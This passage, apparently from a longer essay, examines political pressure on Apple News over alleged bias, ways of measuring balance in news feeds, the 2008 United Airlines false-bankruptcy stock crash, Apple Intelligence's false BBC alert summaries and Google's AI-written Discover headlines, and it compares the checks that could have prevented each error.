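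Ferguson's legal theory, quoted in the FTC's press release, is that favouring news by viewpoint may break the law if it conflicts with a company's terms of service, if consumers would reasonably expect otherwise and the company doesn't tell them, or if it causes them substantial harm that they cannot avoid and that no benefit outweighs. On paper this is a rule about honesty, since a company that promised neutral selection and secretly excluded one side would have deceived its customers. Ferguson denied that the FTC was acting as "the speech police", according to TheWrap's *FTC Accuses Apple News of Promoting ‘Left-Wing News Outlets’*.

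But Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart* (2026) points out that the letter cites no specific term that Apple might have broken. Without a broken promise, the theory depends on what officials think consumers expect, and Apple could most easily satisfy those officials by featuring more conservative outlets. Later that month Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on consumer protection and technology, sent Apple her own questions and a deadline. Neither letter proves that Apple's selection was fair, and neither compelled Apple to act. As in the campaigns of the 1960s, a political group collected the evidence and sympathetic officials applied the pressure. The FTC has less leverage than the FCC had, since Apple News needs no licence.

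AI companies have received similar letters. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, a Republican, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly placed Trump last when asked to rank recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to give a ranking. The same month Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet a standard of "ideological neutrality". That condition applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, just as the 1912 conditions applied only to publications that wanted the postal subsidy, but officials will again have to decide what counts as neutral.

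### Measuring balance

The evidence against Apple was a count of the items Apple News featured in January. *Apple Questioned by GOP Senator on News App's Alleged Bias* (Rabello, 2026) reports Blackburn's claim that 440 came from left-leaning outlets and none from right-leaning ones. An article cited in Blackburn's letter gives the total as 620, so 71% came from left-leaning outlets.

A zero on one side deserves an explanation. But the count classifies outlets rather than articles, so a football report from a left-leaning newspaper counts as left-wing content. There is also no agreed baseline. Apple could aim for equal numbers from each side, shares that match each outlet's readership, or shares that match the articles available to it, and each would lead to a different conclusion. The Gateway Pundit, one of the allegedly suppressed outlets, had settled a libel suit in 2024 with two election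 workers it had falsely accused of fraud. An editor who excluded it for inaccuracy would make the count less balanced.

Position complicates matters further, because people mostly read the top of a list. Suppose ten articles on a referendum appear in a feed, five from each side, and an article in position *i* gets attention in proportion to 1/*i*. Side A's share of the attention is then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} 1/i}$$

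If side A has the top five positions, it gets 78% of the attention, although a simple count shows balance. If the sides alternate and A comes first, it still gets 61%. The system could balance this by putting each side first half the time. In a personalised feed, researchers would also have to sample many users' lists, because the average could look balanced while each user saw only one side.

The Fairness Doctrine avoided some of this by judging a station's programmes as a whole, so a station could air a contrasting view the following week. An AI assistant has to include any contrasting view in the same answer, because the person may never ask about the subject again. Testers could ask paired questions, such as why Eastmere should close its swimming pool and why it should keep it open, then have supporters of each side rate how fairly the answers put their case. A consistent gap between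 the two groups' ratings would suggest a slant.

Such a test makes sense only where people disagree about values or uncertain predictions. If police arrested a contractor and someone asks whether they arrested the mayor, an answer that gives both versions equal room is worse than one that says they arrested the contractor. Somebody must therefore decide which questions are open, and under the Fairness Doctrine a government agency made the final decision. Independent testers with no power to punish could decide this more safely, especially if they published their questions and ratings so that people who disagreed could repeat the test with their own.

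## United Airlines in 2008 and Apple's news alerts in 2024

Legal duties on ranking mostly concern how companies choose the stories people see, but a company that distributes news can also change what readers understand from a story. In September 2008 software presented an accurate report from 2002 as new, and shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost about three-quarters of their value within minutes. In December 2024 Apple's software shortened an accurate BBC alert into a false one and displayed it under the BBC's name. Neither original item contained an error that an ordinary correction could fix.

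### An old bankruptcy among the popular stories

On 10 December 2002 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that United's parent company had filed for bankruptcy protection. Nearly six years later a copy of the story was still on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper that also belonged to the Tribune Company. The copy had no dateline, the opening line that tells readers where and when a reporter filed a story.

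Early on Sunday 7 September 2008, the *Sun-Sentinel*'s software added a link to this copy to a box of the most-viewed business stories. Tribune later said a single visit had been enough because so few people were using the site at that hour. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives Google's record of what its crawler did next. It copied the business page at 1:17 a.m. Eastern time, when the link wasn't there, and again at 1:36 a.m., when it was. It then followed the link to the article. The only date it found was that day's, at the top of the page, so Google News indexed the story as new. Google did not show the story on its headline pages, but people could find it by searching.

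The story then did no apparent harm for about 33 hours, according to CJR's *UAL and Bloomberg, Revisited* (2008). On Monday morning a reporter at Income Securities Advisors, a newsletter that follows the bonds of troubled companies, ran a routine search for "bankruptcy 2008". The Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008) reports that the story looked new to the reporter because of its date and an item about Hurricane Ike on the same page. The reporter posted a one-line summary to Bloomberg's terminals, which traders use to follow prices and news.

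*The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, reconstructs the trading that followed.

| Eastern time, 8 September | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 a.m. | The newsletter posts its summary | $11.85 |
| 11:00 | The shares reach their lowest point, after three minutes of steep falls | $3.00 |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading in the shares | About $8 |
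| 11:29 | Bloomberg tells its users that the story dates from December 2002 | No trading |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The shares had closed at $12.30 on Friday, so at their lowest they were down 76%.

Sources disagree about when Bloomberg's own journalists reported United's denial. Carvalho and colleagues put it at 11:16, after the trading halt, and CJR at 11:06, just before it. The Los Angeles Times also places the denial before the halt. In either case, the price had begun to recover before Nasdaq acted, perhaps because some traders had opened the article and noticed how old it was. According to CJR, Bloomberg News followed the denial a minute later with a mistaken headline, citing the *Tribune*, that United had filed for bankruptcy, but by then trading had stopped.

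### Google's account and Tribune's

Tribune first suggested that Google had started the trouble by sending readers to the old story, which pushed it into the box. Google's timeline contradicts this. Cohen notes that Tribune itself confirmed the first visitor from Google News arrived after the story had appeared in the box.

Two days after the crash, Tribune made a different argument, according to Talking Biz News' *Tribune Co. now blames Google for problems with United Air story* (2008). Tribune said Google's crawler could not distinguish breaking news from old stories that people were reading. It said it had noticed the problem months earlier and had asked Google to stop crawling its newspapers' sites for Google News. It also said the crawler had visited the story many times before, most recently the previous week, and that the story's web address had never changed.

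Google has the better of the argument about the date. Tribune ran the page, and it placed the current date above an undated article and advertised the article as popular. A human reader was misled in the same way as the crawler. But if Tribune's records were right, Google had evidence of its own that the story was old, because

$$\text{date of the story} \;\le\; \text{date of the crawler's first visit to it}$$

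Newspapers reuse web addresses for things like live coverage, so the software would also have had to check that the text was the same. That check is simple if the company has kept its earlier copy.

Tribune also blamed everyone who passed the story on. Out-Law News quotes its complaint that none of them had "actually bothered to read the story itself". The complaint is self-serving but fair, because the readers' comments under the article dated from 2002, and the article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12. The newsletter's reporter could also have called the airline. United's denial was on Bloomberg's terminals within 23 minutes of the newsletter's post, even on the later timing, so checking would have taken less than half an hour.

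Bloomberg had labelled the item as coming from an outside contributor. CJR thinks it would be silly to treat Bloomberg as the author, but holds it ultimately responsible because it decides who may post on its terminals. Dow Jones, a rival, told CJR that its journalists edited any outside material before it ran on its wire. The same rule at Bloomberg would have delayed every contributor's items, and traders pay for speed. Bloomberg could have applied the rule only to reports of bankruptcies, which are rare and easy to confirm.

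### A week of depressed prices

By the time trading resumed, Bloomberg had been telling its users for an hour that the story was a mistake. The shares might have been expected to return to roughly the price they would have had without it. To estimate that price, Carvalho and colleagues used six months of earlier data to measure how United's shares moved with the American stock market, airline shares worldwide and the price of oil:

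$$r_{U} - r = c + \beta_M (r_M - r) + \beta_A (r_A - r) + \beta_O (r_O - r) + e$$

$r_U$ is the return on United's shares over a short period, $r$ is the return on a safe investment, and $r_M$, $r_A$ and $r_O$ are the returns on the market, airlines and oil. The constant $c$ and the three $\beta$s come from the earlier data, and $e$ is whatever the other terms don't explain. The researchers then put in the actual movements of the market, airlines and oil from 8 September onwards, and compared the predicted share price with United's real one.

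The shares ended Monday 11.2% below Friday's close. Over the rest of the week they differed from the estimate by 19% on average, and on Thursday they fell as low as $9.12. They did not match the estimate again until 16 September, the seventh trading day, and then stayed close to it for the rest of the period studied.

Shares in four other airlines fell too, although the story was not about them. They were down 26% to 32% at their lowest, closed 2.5% to 5.3% down, and also took about a week to return to their estimated level. At the lowest prices, the five companies together had lost about $3.5 billion in market value.

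The researchers could not explain the slow recovery. If traders had been avoiding United's shares, trading should have been thin, but it was mostly heavier than usual. If the episode had made investors doubt all information about the company, the price should have swung more widely on the following days, but it did not. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed a week after the false report, and United had close ties to a bank that was also important to Lehman, but adding bank shares to the model hardly changed the result.

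One case can't establish how markets generally respond to a correction, particularly a case from that month. The model explained only about 40% of the movement in United's shares, so other news about the company may account for some of the gap. The false report may also have made investors think harder about a real risk, since United had lost money that year. That would be a rational response, and no correction could undo it. The researchers mention a similar case from 2000, when a fake press release cut the share price of Emulex, a technology company, by more than 58%. The fraud was exposed the same day, but the shares still closed 6.5% down.

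### How Apple merged the BBC's alerts

News organisations send short alerts to people who have installed their apps, and a phone normally displays each one as an editor wrote it. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for recent Apple devices, could combine several alerts from one app into one rewritten alert on the locked screen. A small icon marked it as a summary, but the text still appeared under the publisher's name. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the language model has about three billion weights and is small enough to run on the phone itself. As a result, nobody at Apple or the BBC saw a summary before the reader did.

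Apple launched the feature in Britain in December 2024. The same week, the BBC sent an alert about Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson. It reported in 17 words that the "CEO shooting suspect" had had an angry outburst outside court while fighting extradition to New York. Apple's model reduced this to "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The false line appeared before summaries of two other stories, about Syria and South Korea. The BBC found those two summaries accurate.

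The BBC complained to Apple but could do little for its readers. It had no false article to correct, and it presumably couldn't tell which phones had shown the summary, since that depended on which alerts had accumulated on each phone. If it had sent a new alert denying the story, Apple's software might have summarised that alert too.

The fault was already public. Ken Schwencke, the author of Quakebot, who by then worked for the news organisation ProPublica, had posted a screenshot of a 21 November summary of alerts from *The New York Times*. The summary included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot.

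The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* reports that Apple did not respond to the broadcaster until 6 January 2025. Three days earlier, two more false summaries had appeared under the BBC's name. In one, Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, though he had not yet played the final. In the other, the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Apple promised an update that would make it clearer when the text was its own summary. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, objected that this "just transfers the responsibility to users". The objection is strong, because people read lock-screen summaries to avoid opening the article.

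Apple gave way on 16 January, after another error involving *The Washington Post*. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that it switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps. People testing the next version of the phone's software lost the feature first, and SAN's *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* notes that everyone else had to wait for the finished update.

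### The terms of its return

The summaries returned in a test version in July 2025 and for all users that autumn. Users must now choose whether they want them for news apps. Those who accept see a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*). Each news summary appears in italics under the words "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and users choose again, for each app, whether to continue.

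These terms cover consent and labelling. Apple has explained little about what it did to make the summaries more accurate, and the public evidence is thin. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* says its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week across all apps but, a month after the public return, could not recall any new ones and had found no reports of others. That is encouraging, but few people compare a summary with the alerts behind it. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* had already reported odd news summaries in the test version.

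A more systematic test came in February 2026, in *On-Device Foundational Biases* by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The group gave Apple's model 900 short texts that mentioned two people and left unclear which of them a statement applied to. In 15% of cases the model invented a link. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, and the model attributed the result to the gay client. A Google model a third of the size made such errors in 6% of cases, so having to fit on a phone is not enough to excuse the Apple model's error rate.

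The texts were deliberately ambiguous, so 15% is not an error rate for news. But headlines are often ambiguous too, because editors leave words out. "Shooting suspect" doesn't specify who shot whom, and a model that has to produce four words may well guess.

Apple still displayed the red warning in August 2026. That month, Pearl (2026), in *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News*, described reports that the company was negotiating to pay publishers to supply its assistant, Siri, with up-to-date news. Such contracts would give publishers a chance to demand better terms for the alerts.

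### Google's four-word headlines

Google began a similar experiment in late 2025 with Discover, the personalised feed on many Android phones. For some users it replaced publishers' headlines with AI-written ones of about four words. Android Authority, The Decoder and CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026) give examples.

| What the publisher reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
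| Valve's new gaming computer looks like a console, but readers shouldn't expect a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| The opposite of a reversal of the American ban on foreign drones | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |
| Readers who want faster charging should buy the "slower" charger | "Qi2 slows down older Pixels" |
| One AMD graphics card outsold a whole range of Nvidia's at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |

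The last of these is misleading more than false, since it leaves out that the figures came from a single shop.

Readers had little chance of knowing who was responsible for an error. MobileSyrup (2025) found that the AI label appeared only after readers tapped "See more", and that it did not specify whether AI had written the headline, the summary or both. Google called the feature a small test, then confirmed in January 2026 that it would continue. It told CJR that the AI-written lines were titles for "trending topics", not rewritten headlines, but they look like headlines and often link to just one story.

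In March *The Verge*, a technology site, found that Google was also rewriting headlines in ordinary search results. Google said this was another small experiment, which matched titles to people's searches, and that it had no plans to introduce it widely.

Google already has a suitable rule for this. PC Gamer, whose own article appeared in Discover as "BG3 players exploit children", points out that Google tells publishers not to write "release date revealed" above a story that reveals no release date. Publishers that do so may be demoted. Google's headline "Steam Machine price revealed" breaks the same rule. Regulators or publishers could reasonably begin by asking Google to apply the rule to its own headlines.

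### Which check would have worked

Each error had at least one ordinary remedy, but the original story's publisher could have applied only the first remedy in the table.

| Error | Check that would have stopped it | Who could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| The *Sun-Sentinel* promotes an undated story | Print the full date on every article | The Tribune Company, in its page design |
| Google News treats the story as new | Compare the page with earlier copies | Google, if it had crawled the page before |
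| Traders read that United is bankrupt | Read the whole article and call the company | The newsletter, or Bloomberg before letting it post |
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | Check the headline against the alert | Apple |
| "US reverses foreign drone ban" | Check the headline against the article | Google |

Adding a date takes almost no effort and would probably have prevented the 2008 error, since both the crawler and the reporter looked for one. Google could have required every article in Google News to carry its original date in machine-readable form. Bloomberg could have required its contributors by contract to confirm bankruptcies.

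Checking a headline takes more work. A search for matching words would have passed Apple's two most notorious summaries, because the BBC's alert contained "shooting" and the report about Netanyahu concerned an "arrest" warrant. A second model could compare the meanings instead, and Apple and Google can make it strict because they can display the publisher's own words whenever the result is uncertain. They could also let publishers supply a four-word version of each headline.

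It is harder to find anyone who could require this of Apple. The BBC had no contract covering the wording of the summaries. Europe's labelling duty for AI-written text probably doesn't apply to them, because only the phone's owner sees each summary. Even if it did, a label wouldn't have corrected the false Mangione alert.

### Halting trading and switching off summaries

A wire service's withdrawal notice is meant to stop a particular story. Nasdaq instead halted trading in United's shares so that people could not act on the story, and Apple shut down the software that was producing the errors.

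Nasdaq acted much faster, but still too late for many investors. It halted trading 14 minutes after the newsletter's post, seven minutes after the shares had reached their lowest price. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at $3 received $3,000 for a holding worth about $11,250 when trading resumed, and Nasdaq let such sales stand. The halt mainly helped by preventing trades for 83 minutes while United and Bloomberg explained the mistake.

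An automatic trigger would have done better. In 2010, after a different crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in large companies' shares whenever the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Under that rule, trading in United's shares would have paused at around $10.67. The exchange could have acted on the unusual speed of the price change alone, without knowing whether the story was true.

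Apple had no comparable trigger. It suspended the feature about five weeks after the BBC complained and eight weeks after the "Netanyahu arrested" summary, and even then each phone needed new software. The suspension ended the errors for every news app at once and lasted about eight months. Users also lost the accurate summaries, but that was a small loss because they still received the original alerts. A trading halt does more harm because it prevents people from selling when they need to for reasons unrelated to the news.

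Apple could have acted on the day of the complaint, because pausing the summaries would have done so little harm. It could adopt a rule that summaries for an app stop as soon as the publisher reports a false one and resume when Apple has found the cause. Phones could check a list on Apple's servers so that the pause takes effect within minutes. If a publisher complained without good reason, its readers would just see its own alerts again.

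Google could do the same with Discover as long as there is a publisher's headline to restore. *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* (Southern, 2026) describes an internal Google roadmap for an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events that nobody has published an article on. If an item in that feed were false, Google would have no original to put in its place, and no publisher would be in a position to notice the wrong wording.
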